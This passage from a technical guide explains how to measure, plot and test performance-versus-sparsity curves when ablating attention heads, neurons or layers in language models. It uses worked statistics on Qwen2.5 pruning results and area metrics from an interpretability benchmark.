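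Repeating the removal steps around a drop with a second replacement value can also help show what the missing components did. If performance drops when their outputs are replaced with zeros but not with task averages, they were probably supplying something that every prompt of that kind needs, such as the signal that a name comes next. The model may still be able to work out which name.

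## Measuring and drawing the curve

Every point on a performance-versus-sparsity curve is a test score with some error. A curve with a dozen points will have a steepest step even if nothing unusual happened there, and a different set of test questions might have put that step elsewhere. Most of the work in drawing a good curve goes into distinguishing real losses from this kind of chance variation.

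### Separate questions for ranking, locating and confirming

A complete test needs three non-overlapping sets of questions: one to rank the components, one to draw the curve and locate the drop, and one to check the drop. For their mathematics models, Siam and colleagues kept the ranking problems separate from the official test of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. But they used the test scores to find that accuracy falls faster beyond 15–20% sparsity, one of their main findings, and had no third set to check it on.

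Checking the steepest drop on new questions matters because the steepest of twelve steps is partly the one where chance lowered the score most, so the drop tends to shrink when measured again. The check takes little compute because only the removals on either side of the drop need repeating.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task, and it provides ready-made data splits. Its task of choosing the right name in a sentence has 10,000 examples for training, 10,000 for tuning, 1,000 for public testing and 1,000 that the organisers keep private. The private examples use names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test sets. Other tasks have far fewer examples, and one about the colours of objects has only 50 private questions.

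Sometimes the split has to be coarser than by question. The benchmark's arithmetic task has six wordings of each sum, so all six belong in the same set. If the claim is about a general ability, the split should be by task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, they scored heads on 26 tasks and used 19 other tasks to measure the effect of removing heads.

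### A graded score beside a pass-or-fail one

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. A graded score also records by how much. For the sentence in which John gives someone a drink, the usual choice is the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token:

d = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The model prefers the right name whenever d is above zero. Suppose d is 3.0 in the intact model, 0.4 after one head is removed, and −0.1 after a second is removed as well. Accuracy changes only at the second removal, although the first caused 84% of the total drop in d. Averaging over many sentences reduces this delay, because d crosses zero at a different point for each sentence, but accuracy can still start to fall well after d does.

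Probabilities can distort the curve in a similar way. If only the two names are possible, the probability of "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. Lowering d from 5 to 3 reduces the probability from 0.993 to 0.953, while lowering d from 1 to −1 reduces it from 0.73 to 0.27. So a steady decline in the logit difference can look like a flat stretch followed by a sharp drop. The choice of metric also affects which parts of a model seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward layers at the last token of a sentence's subject seemed more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

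For ordinary text, average loss is easier to plot than perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that loss. The pruned Llama model's perplexities of 288 and 548,000 correspond to losses of 5.7 and 13.2, which fit on one axis.

A graded score also has to measure the right ability. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt. They used two measures that researchers had already applied to learning from context. One was accuracy on tasks with ten examples each, and the other was a loss-based score of how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the larger models, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the loss-based score. Someone who drew only the loss-based curve would have picked the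 wrong heads as critical for learning a task from examples.

Both curves need a line at the score that guessing would give. With two names, that's 50% accuracy or a logit difference of zero. For word problems with free-form answers, it's close to 0%. This baseline also depends on the scoring rule. On the benchmark's four-option colour questions, GPT-2 small scores only 6%, because it can produce any token and often doesn't produce one of the four letters. If scoring is limited to the probabilities of those letters, the chance level is 25%.

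### Coarse steps, then fine ones

In GPT-2 small, a 10% step removes 14 or 15 of the 144 heads, too many to single one out. Measuring after every single head would take 144 evaluations. It's cheaper to measure at ten coarse steps and then remove heads one at a time within the step where the drop occurred, which takes 13 or 14 more. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give similar advice for experiments that swap activations between prompts: start with large parts of the model and then move to smaller ones. (A coarse pass can miss a score that falls and recovers within one step, so a few extra points in the flat stretch are worth having.)

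The sparsity levels don't have to be evenly spaced. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) disabled 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 15 and 20% of heads, starting with those that scored highest for a particular role. Their largest models had 576 heads, so they disabled 5 heads at the first point and 115 at the last. This spacing puts most of the measurements early in the curve, where the highest-scoring heads are disabled.

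Even 1% steps can be far too coarse for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were enough to reproduce almost all of its ability to match verbs to their subjects ("the parents are", not "is"), and that disabling them nearly eliminated this ability. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so each 5% step would remove about 23,000, and the whole collapse would happen between the intact model and the first pruned measurement.

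When the most important components go first, it's better to double the total number removed at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and use a logarithmic horizontal axis, which gives each doubling the same width. This axis can't show zero, so the intact model's score has to appear as a horizontal line. The slope can also mislead, because the same width covers the removal of one head at the left and 64 at the right. Dividing each drop in score by the number of components removed in that step shows whether a steep-looking stretch is really steep.

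### The random baseline

At each step, the random comparison removals should take out the same number and type of components as the ranked removals. One random order isn't enough, because it may remove the critical heads early by chance. Siam and colleagues used two, and Mueller and colleagues averaged over three. Kapl and colleagues used three random sets for a slow test in which the model writes out answers, and sixteen for a loss-based test. They plotted the mean with a grey band showing its standard error.

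Five random orders are a reasonable minimum for showing the spread, but they aren't strong evidence by themselves, since a worthless ranking would still score below all five one time in six. The band should show the standard deviation, which describes how much random sets differ from one another. The standard error of the mean shrinks as more random orders are added, even though the sets vary as much as before, so it can make an ordinary ranked set look exceptional.

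Each random set should also have the same number of components in each layer as the ranked set. *Thought Anchors* (2025) disabled "receiver heads", whose attention concentrates on a few sentences of a model's reasoning. These heads are more common in late layers, so if the control heads had come from anywhere in the model, any difference could have been due to the layers rather than the type of head. The control therefore disabled the same number of other heads in each layer. This is impossible when more than half of a layer's heads are to be disabled as receiver heads. That was the case in some late layers when 512 heads were disabled, about 27% of the total, so the controls for those layers had to include some receiver heads.

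An easy way to keep the match along a whole curve is to go down the ranked list and, for each head, remove a random remaining head from the same layer instead. The random orders will include some top-ranked heads, and the ranked and random sets become identical in any layer once all its heads are removed. If resources allow, an unmatched baseline is also worth drawing. A ranked curve that falls below the unmatched band but stays inside the matched one suggests that the choice of layers matters, but doesn't show that the ranking found the right heads within them.

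Another useful comparison is with a ranking that ignores the target neuron. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) compared keeping only the inputs most relevant to each feed-forward neuron with keeping the components whose activations vary most overall. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, the advantage of choosing inputs for each neuron faded as the share kept fell from 10% to 5%. The paper calls these shares "sparsity levels", so a reader who mistakes them for shares removed would read the curve backwards.

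### How much error each point has

If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score. The table gives the values for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions.

| Questions | SE when 50% are right | SE when 90% are right | 95% interval at 50% |
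|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | ±7.7 points |
| 1,319 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points | ±2.7 points |

The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Siam and colleagues' smallest code model lost 15.2 points on HumanEval early on, with a standard error of about 5.4, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At the next step, its score went from 47.56% to 45.12%, a difference of four questions, which could easily be noise. The larger mathematics model lost 1.2 points on GSM8K at its first step, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the two scores alone don't clearly show that the first removals did any harm.

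This calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. All points on a curve should use the same ones. Some questions are hard for the intact model and the pruned model alike, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted question by question. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only before a removal, and c the number it gets right only afterwards. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

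SE_paired = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a model gets 82 of 164 questions right before a removal and 66 afterwards, a loss of 9.8 points. The unpaired standard error is 5.5 points, so the loss is 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The paired standard error also takes into account which questions changed. If the model lost 20 correct answers and gained 4, the paired standard error is 2.9 points and the loss is 3.4 standard errors.

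Averaging several answers to each question further reduces the noise. For a typical pair of models that get about half of HumanEval right, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2–4 with both pairing and averaging. The gain should be larger for neighbouring points on a curve, because they come from nearly identical models. Always taking the model's most likely token, as Siam and colleagues did, makes the answers repeatable but doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions. A logit difference needs no sampled answers, so only the choice of questions adds noise.

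These formulas assume that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, violates this assumption because its 9,622 questions are about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. For reworded questions, it resamples whole questions, with all their wordings, instead of single wordings.

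### When normalising hides a weak start

Models start from different scores, so Siam and colleagues compare them by relative accuracy loss:

relative loss = (A_original − A_pruned) / A_original × 100%

At 35% sparsity, the larger code model's score fell from 85.37% to 43.29%, a relative loss of 49%, and the smaller one's fell from 62.80% to 6.71%, a relative loss of 89%. Normalising works here because both models could do the task before pruning.

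Relative accuracy loss can understate the damage from pruning when the original model scores near chance. If a model scores 30% on four-option questions and 27% after pruning, the relative loss is only 10%. But guessing gives 25%, so the model lost 3 of its 5 points above chance, or 60%. The chance-corrected formula accounts for this by replacing A_original in the denominator with A_original − chance. It also makes clear how small the original margin was. With 164 questions, the standard error of the starting score is 3.6 points, so the original model may have been no better than chance. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, and avoided this problem by using only models that scored at least 75% on the task. A normalised curve should have the raw starting score printed beside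 it.

### What a full run costs

A reasonable first run has 12 sparsity levels, one ranked order, five random orders and three tasks: the target and two for comparison. (The comparison tasks show whether the model has lost more than the target ability.) That makes

12 × (1 + 5) × 3 = 216 evaluations

The intact model adds three evaluations, one per task, because it's the same for every order. Removing components in the opposite ranked order adds 12 × 3 = 36. If a drop appears in GPT-2 small, measuring up to 14 points inside it for the ranked order and five random orders takes at most 84 evaluations on the target task. Confirming the drop on fresh questions at two levels for all six orders takes another 12.

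With 1,000 questions per task, the first run needs 216,000 answers. This is quick when a single pass through the model gives the logit difference, but slow when the model has to write out a solution. If money is short, it's usually better to start with fewer sparsity levels than to cut questions or random orders, because levels are easy to add once the drop is visible.

### Summarising a curve by its area

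Comparing dozens of rankings calls for one number per curve, and Mueller and colleagues define two. They plot the fraction kept, k, instead of the fraction removed. At each k they keep the highest-ranked connections between components, replace the rest with values from another input, and calculate

f = (m_k − m_0) / (m_1 − m_0)

where m_k is the logit difference with a fraction k kept, m_0 is the value with nothing kept, and m_1 is the intact model's value. The intact model therefore has f = 1. The summaries are

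CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the intact model's level, and zero is best. Both work just as well for attention heads, where k is the share of heads kept.

In practice, people measure f at a few points, join them with straight lines and add up the areas. Here are three invented curves:

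| Curve | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Slope | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Overshoot | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.475 |

For the cliff, CPR is 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.625. This model keeps all its performance with half its components removed and has none left with three-quarters removed. The slope starts falling immediately and has no comparable collapse, but the area under it is the same. Neither summary shows whether a curve has a sharp drop or where it occurs.

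The overshoot curve has the same CPR but a worse CMD, because f rises above 1. This happens when removing components that work against the right answer makes the model favour that answer more strongly than before, which is common in practice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CPR of 2.13 for its ranking method, and 3.54 for one model on the name-choosing task. The paper ranks connections by signed scores for CPR and by the absolute size of the scores for CMD, so its CPR and CMD results describe different removal orders.

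The areas also depend on the grid of k values. The benchmark measures f at k = 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 and so on up to 0.5 and 1, so a single straight line covers the half of the axis from 0.5 to 1. If f stays at zero until k = 0.5, that line alone gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings get these values for GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task, so a CPR of 0.25 there doesn't indicate success. The areas for a ranking that requires 1% of the connections and one that requires 5% differ by only about 0.03, although the first set is five times smaller.

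### What the figure and caption must state

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for authors that asks what variation the error bars capture, how the authors calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. A performance-versus-sparsity curve needs those details and several more:

- the exact model, and whether anyone retrained it or adjusted its remaining weights
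- what counts as one component, and how many the model has
- whether the horizontal axis shows the share removed or kept, of what total, and whether it is logarithmic
- the removal order, the score behind the ranking, and any limits per layer
- what replaced the removed outputs, including the data behind any averages
- the questions used for ranking, locating and confirming, with the size of each set
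- the graded score and the pass-or-fail score, with the intact model's raw value and the chance level for each
- a marker at every measured point, with any smoothing declared
- the number of random orders, how they were matched, and what the band shows
- the standard error of the scores, and whether comparisons between points are paired
- the number of components left in each layer on either side of any drop discussed in the text

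## Deciding whether a drop is sharp

A drop is sharp if the curve suddenly gets steeper by more than chance variation in the test questions could explain. A falling curve isn't surprising, because almost any score falls once enough of a model is removed. Sharpness is hard to judge by eye because compressing the horizontal axis makes any slope look steeper.

The experiment by Siam and colleagues is good to practise on because they published accuracies for four models at eight levels of pruning, and removed neurons from the same models in three different orders.

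### The neuron-pruning experiment

The four Qwen2.5 models are a mathematics model and a code model, each in 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions. Siam and colleagues removed only feed-forward neurons because earlier work had found that changing attention does more harm.

They ranked the neurons by selectivity for the target task, using 800 Python programming requests as the target prompts for the code models. They didn't use code as the unrelated material for the mathematics models, or mathematics for the code models, because the two skills may rely on shared structures. So a neuron that serves both can still rank as a mathematics neuron. They also recorded activity only while the model read a prompt, so the ranking could miss neurons that matter mainly while it writes a solution.

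They then removed neurons at seven levels, from about 5% to about 35%. In the "selective" order, they removed the neurons least specific to the target task first, and in the "reverse" order, they removed the most specific first. At every level, all four models kept more accuracy with the selective order than with two random orders.

To count as correct, answers to GSM8K's 1,319 problems had to match the reference exactly, and solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems had to pass hidden tests. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run.

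### Where the curve bends

Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, propose a simple rule for finding where a collapse starts. It's part of BRIDGE, their system for compressing image models. For each sparsity level, the rule compares the next change in accuracy with the previous one:

bend = A(next) − 2 × A(here) + A(previous)

The bend is zero on a straight line with equal steps. A negative value means the curve gets steeper at that point. The collapse starts at the lowest sparsity where the bend is below −0.5, with accuracy measured in percentage points.

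The table applies this to the two 7-billion-parameter models in the selective order.

| Neurons removed | Mathematics accuracy | Bend | Code accuracy | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.47 | | 85.37 | |
| 5.41% | 93.25 | +0.16 | 81.71 | +1.22 |
| 10.14% | 92.19 | −1.97 | 79.27 | −2.44 |
| 15.54% | 89.16 | −0.46 | 74.39 | −3.66 |
| 20.27% | 85.67 | +0.69 | 65.85 | +2.45 |
| 25.00% | 82.87 | −11.38 | 59.76 | −2.45 |
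| 30.41% | 68.69 | +3.34 | 51.22 | +0.61 |
| 35.14% | 57.85 | | 43.29 | |

For the mathematics model, the rule puts the start of the collapse at 10%, where the bend is −1.97, but the largest bend by far is at 25%. Siam and colleagues write that all their models decline faster beyond 15–20%. They chose that range partly because failures to finish an answer properly also became much more common there. This model's accuracy curve has no noticeable bend in that range.

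### Whether a bend is larger than the noise

A bend combines three scores, each with its own error, and the middle one counts double. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the bend is

SE_bend = √([p₋(1 − p₋) + 4p(1 − p) + p₊(1 − p₊)] / n)

where p₋, p and p₊ are the three accuracies as fractions and n is the number of questions. For the mathematics model at 10%, this gives 1.84 points. The bend of −1.97 is therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero, well within the noise. At 25% the standard error is 2.62 points, and the bend of −11.38 is 4.3 standard errors from zero.

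The curve has six points where a bend could appear, so one of them may look unusual by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, a bend should exceed roughly 2.6 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The bend at 25% is still well above that threshold.

The −0.5 threshold, by contrast, is much too sensitive for this test. With a standard error of 1.84 points, a perfectly straight curve would fall below it at any given point about 39% of the time. (Liu and colleagues use the level it marks only as a starting point for restoring parts of the model, so a false alarm costs them little.)

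Pairing the scores question by question should reduce the standard error, but the accuracies alone don't determine by how much. In the most favourable case, pruning only ever turns right answers into wrong ones. The standard error at 10% would then be 0.55 points, and the small bend would be convincing. But a few reversals could change that. If 20 of the 1,319 questions had a wrong answer only at 10% and another 20 had a right answer only at 10%, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the bend would be within the noise. Anyone with the individual answers can calculate the real figure by working out the bend for each question and taking the standard error of the mean.

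In the code model, no bend can be distinguished from noise, even under the most favourable assumption. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.61 points, so the −0.5 threshold is smaller than a single problem. The largest downward bend, at 15%, is −3.66 points, or six problems. Its standard error is 8.4 points if the errors are independent and 2.9 points in the most favourable case, so the bend is at most 1.3 standard errors from zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this kind of formula with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it depends on an approximation that works only for large samples.

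The code model's decline may still get faster, and comparing longer stretches of the curve is a more sensitive test of this than comparing neighbouring steps. Pruning the first 15.54% of the model's neurons reduced the number of problems it solved by 18, and pruning the next 19.60% reduced it by another 51. The loss per percentage point of neurons was more than twice as large in the second stretch. The difference is 1.9 standard errors if the errors are independent and 3.3 in the most favourable case. So the curve probably steepens, but the data don't show where, and they give no reason to look for a critical component at any particular level.

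### When unequal steps create a bend

Siam and colleagues' steps are slightly unequal because of rounding to multiples of 128 neurons. The steps vary between 4.73 and 5.41 percentage points in the larger models and alternate between 5.71 and 4.29 in the smaller ones.

The rule treats a wider step as a steeper fall. Suppose one of the smaller models lost exactly 1 point of accuracy for every 1% of neurons removed. Its curve would be straight, but the bend at 10% would be −1.42, which would count as a collapse under the rule. The rule chooses 10% for all four models, and the unequal steps may have contributed to that agreement.

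Dividing each change by the width of its step solves the problem:

change in slope = [A(next) − A(here)] / [s(next) − s(here)] − [A(here) − A(previous)] / [s(here) − s(previous)]

where s is the exact sparsity. In the larger mathematics model, the loss per percentage point of neurons rises from 0.22 to 0.56 points of accuracy at the 10% level, and from 0.59 to 2.62 at the 25% level. So the second bend isn't a product of the spacing.

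BRIDGE's own steps are far more uneven. For most of its image models, each round removes 30% of the remaining weights, so the first step adds 30 percentage points of sparsity, the second 21 and the third 14.7. If performance fell linearly with sparsity, each step would cause a smaller loss than the one before, which makes the rule slower to detect a sharp drop.

The rule can't detect a collapse at the first step, because the intact model has no earlier point to compare with. The smaller code model had its largest loss at the first step and a much smaller one at the next, so the bend between the two steps is +12.80. As a result, the rule misses the steepest part of the curve and marks the following level instead.

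The best-supported bend in the larger mathematics model lies between 25% and 30%, an interval in which Siam and colleagues removed 28,672 neurons, 1,024 from each of 28 layers. The extra loss could have come from a few of these neurons or from thousands that each contributed a little. Smaller steps within that interval would help to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep but gradual one.

### How pass-or-fail scoring makes a cliff

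A pass-or-fail score can fall suddenly even when the damage builds up steadily. On a multiple-choice question, the equivalent of the logit difference is the margin, which is the model's score for the correct option minus its highest score for a wrong option. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. Suppose each round of pruning lowers every margin by one unit, and the margins follow a bell curve across questions.

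| Average margin | Accuracy if the spread is 0.5 | Accuracy if the spread is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 2% | 31% |

How sharply accuracy drops depends partly on the test. The damage is the same in both columns, but when the questions are very alike, nearly all the margins cross zero together and accuracy falls abruptly. When the questions vary more, accuracy declines gradually.

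In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this margin inside three models. After each layer, they applied the model's final rescaling and output matrix to its internal state and read off the scores for the answer options. Averaged over many questions, the margin was negative in the early layers and crossed zero once, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before the crossing the "silent phase" and those after it the "decisive phase".

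They then removed layers one at a time, starting with whichever changed its input least, and recalculated the ranking after every removal. The layers that went first were mostly in the decisive phase. The margin shrank but stayed positive, so most answers were still right. In Llama 3 8B, the first eleven layers removed all came from layers 18 to 28. The twelfth was layer 17, and the resulting model, with 37.5% of its layers gone, had collapsed. (If a removal did sudden damage, the method restarted from a different set. When it reached eight layers, for example, it put layers 18, 19 and 20 back and removed layers 25 to 28 instead. A step on this curve can therefore combine removals with restorations.)

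Across combinations of model and task, the depth of the crossing, where the model settles on its answer, had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers that could be removed before the collapse. A later crossing leaves fewer layers to remove after it. Qwen3-4B has only 17% of its depth in the decisive phase, compared with about 40% for the two Llama models.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on three models, two of which cross at almost the same depth. Much of the correlation may reflect a difference between Qwen and Llama. Testing each model on several tasks adds points to the graph without adding independent models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the intact Llama 2 7B never reached a positive margin, so it had no crossing to measure. Shi and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

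They argue that the collapse is structural, not gradual. They say the silent phase builds up to a decision, and a model that loses part of this phase no longer has enough layers to reach one. As evidence, they compared a half-pruned Llama 3 8B with the original. The pruned model's final internal state most resembled layer 24 of the original when averaged over all tokens, but only layer 9 at the token where the model had to choose an answer. Pruning seemed to preserve much of the later processing, but not the model's ability to reach a decision.

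Their other results fit this account less well and suggest that particular layers are critical, rather than the silent phase as a whole. Removing layer 16 from the silent phase of Llama 3 8B left an average score of 74.83% on seven tests, close to the 75.91% left by removing layer 19 from the decisive phase. Removing layer 17 left 68.74%. Qwen3-4B also hadn't collapsed with 11% of its layers removed, including layer 2, which is very early in its silent phase.

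As Shi and colleagues removed more layers from Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, the margin at the end of the model fell steadily until it passed zero. This suggests that some of the sharp drop in accuracy on a sparsity curve comes from the scoring. The margin does change abruptly from one layer to the next within the intact model, but that is a separate finding about how the model reaches an answer.

### Checking the cliff with a graded score

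Scoring doesn't explain every cliff. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models. Without retraining, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and the loss on ordinary text both jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same sparsity. Since loss is a graded measure, the models really had broken down. After light retraining, accuracy still dropped suddenly, but the loss rose slowly and in a nearly straight line through the same region. A cliff in accuracy can therefore appear with or without one in a graded score, and the graded score has to be plotted as well to tell the two cases apart.

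A test can also exaggerate damage by requiring many steps to go right. If a solution has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the solution is right 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 60%, and at 90% it falls to 35%. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports a similar effect in Llama 2 70B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with any amount of pruning, while accuracy on knowledge questions stayed flat at first. But accuracy on HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice, also fell immediately, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

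One way round this is to test a single step. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed individual layers from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some removals caused sharp drops in mathematics or code. To check whether the models had merely lost the ability to write long solutions, the researchers gave them 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and measured the probability of the first token of the correct answer, so the models didn't have to write anything out. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing layers near the middle also lowered that probability substantially. The model had become worse at arithmetic itself, so its drop on GSM8K wasn't just an effect of having to get many steps right.

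For the mathematics model of Siam and colleagues, a graded curve might measure the probability the model gives each correct final answer after a correct written solution. If that probability also fell much faster after 25% sparsity, the sharp drop in accuracy would be good evidence of sudden damage to the model. If it fell steadily, the model may have started getting many problems wrong at about the same sparsity. It could still depend on critical components, but the sparsity at which accuracy drops wouldn't be a reliable guide to them.

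### Whether the cliff belongs to the model

Liu and colleagues claim that the limit of compression is "an intrinsic property of the model" and doesn't come from the pruning method. They pruned two image classifiers, either all at once or over many rounds, and performance dropped sharply at some point every time. In VGG16, an older design without attention, the drop came at about 98% sparsity when they removed single weights and about 90% when they removed whole units. In ViT, a transformer for images, it came at about 60%.

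The evidence supports part of this claim. Cliffs seem common in heavily pruned networks, and Pesce and He (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, also found them in small networks trained to recognise handwritten characters. They compare the collapse to a phase transition in physics, in which a system suddenly changes state. But even if a cliff is inevitable, it may not have one fixed location. Liu and colleagues found two different limits for VGG16, depending on what they removed, and they accept that the exact boundary varies with the pruning settings.

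Siam and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a fixed share of components at which removal makes performance collapse. With about 10% of its neurons gone, the larger mathematics model had collapsed under the reverse order but still scored 92.19% under the selective order. The type of component, the share removed and the test were the same, so only the choice of neurons could have made the difference. The limit moved from 10% to beyond 35% when the order changed, so it depends on both the model and the order. Liu and colleagues didn't test the effect of order, because they always tried to remove the least useful parts first.

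Retraining may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues retrained their networks after each round of pruning, and so did Pesce and He. Siam and colleagues' curves come from models that were not retrained. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* tested both cases in Llama 2 70B. Without retraining, accuracy held up much longer when the layers removed were the ones that changed their input least, rather than simply the deepest ones (apart from the last). With retraining, the two curves were very similar.

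A retrained network may have a limit that depends mostly on how much of it is left. A diagnostic curve is drawn without retraining, and its shape depends on the order in which components are removed. An intrinsic limit would make these curves less useful, because the position of the drop would depend little on which components had just been removed.

### Why published thresholds differ

In *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) applied several structured pruning methods to Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They concluded that the model collapses at around 50% sparsity, a figure that is frequently quoted. "Model hemorrhage" is their term for the performance a model loses when people compress or otherwise modify it.

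Their own figures vary greatly. The last column gives the first measured sparsity at which perplexity exceeded 20, a cut-off chosen here only for comparison.

| Method | Perplexity at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | First above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 13.8 | 27.5 | 316.7 | 20% |
| FLAP | 13.5 | 20.3 | 42.8 | 30% |
| SLEB | 6.5 | 13.8 | 106.2 | 40% |
| LLM-Pruner, retrained | 6.5 | 10.6 | 24.5 | 50% |
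| SliceGPT | 5.7 | 8.2 | 19.5 | 60% |
| SliceGPT, retrained | 5.5 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 70% |

At 50% sparsity, the worst perplexity is about 31 times the best. The same model on the same text passes the cut-off anywhere between 20% and 70% sparsity, depending on the method. The methods also remove different parts of the model. SLEB removes whole layers, for example, while SliceGPT deletes rows and columns from the weight matrices. Four of the six curves stop at 50%, so they can't show whether anything special happens there.

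Plotting perplexity instead of loss also makes the collapse look more sudden than it is. For SliceGPT without retraining, perplexity rises by 7.4 between 40% and 50% and by 12.5 between 50% and 60%. Loss rises by almost the same amount in both steps, 0.48 and then 0.49. The damage has been growing since the first step, with no sharp change at 50%.

The threshold also depends on the model. With SliceGPT, Ma and colleagues saw perplexity rise significantly once sparsity passed 50% in Llama 3 8B, but only after 70% in OPT-6.7B, an older model of similar size. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, accuracy on knowledge questions collapsed when 45–55% of layers were removed from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models.

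Changing the task also changes the result. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a single layer hurt performance on mathematics and code far more than on summarising news articles, and that the most damaging layers to remove differed between models. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) defines the limit as the point where a model falls below 90% of its original performance. Its models could be pruned by up to about 30% before reaching that limit on language-understanding tasks, but by only about 10% when the test was predicting ordinary text.

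The definition of a sharp drop matters even for a single curve. For the larger mathematics model, 90% of the original accuracy is 85.02%, which the curve crosses between 20% and 25% sparsity. BRIDGE's rule gives 10%, Siam and colleagues name 15–20%, and the largest bend is at 25%. None of these figures is wrong. A 90% rule reflects how much pruning someone is willing to tolerate, and even a model losing accuracy in a straight line would eventually cross that threshold, so only a bend shows that the rate of loss has changed.

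*Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) describes later work by Ma and colleagues that treats these thresholds as phase transitions. In that work, pruning, storing weights less precisely and simplifying matrices each rely on a different kind of redundancy. If that's right, each form of compression should have its own limit, and a limit measured for one wouldn't apply to another.

A threshold is therefore most useful when reported as an interval on a particular curve. For example, the larger mathematics model began to lose GSM8K accuracy about four times as fast once somewhere between 20.27% and 30.41% of its feed-forward neurons had been removed, starting with the least selective and without retraining. The change can't be located more exactly because those are the measured levels on either side of 25%.

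## Tracing a drop to particular components

A sharp drop shows that something in the last batch mattered, given everything removed earlier. That batch can contain many candidates. In the larger mathematics model, the step where accuracy fell fastest removed 28,672 neurons.

### Restoring the last batch

The search starts from the damaged model. It restores half of the last batch of removed components, leaves everything else out, and measures performance again. It then repeats the measurement with the halves swapped.

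Suppose removing 40 heads from a model lowers its score only from 96 to 90. Removing the next batch of eight heads, A to H, then lowers the score to 40.

| Heads missing | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| The earlier 40 | 90 |
| The earlier 40 and A–H | 40 |
| The earlier 40 and E–H (A–D restored) | 71 |
| The earlier 40 and A–D (E–H restored) | 59 |
| The earlier 40 and all of A–H except C | 68 |
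| The earlier 40 and all of A–H except F | 56 |
| The earlier 40 and all of A–H except any one other head | 41 |

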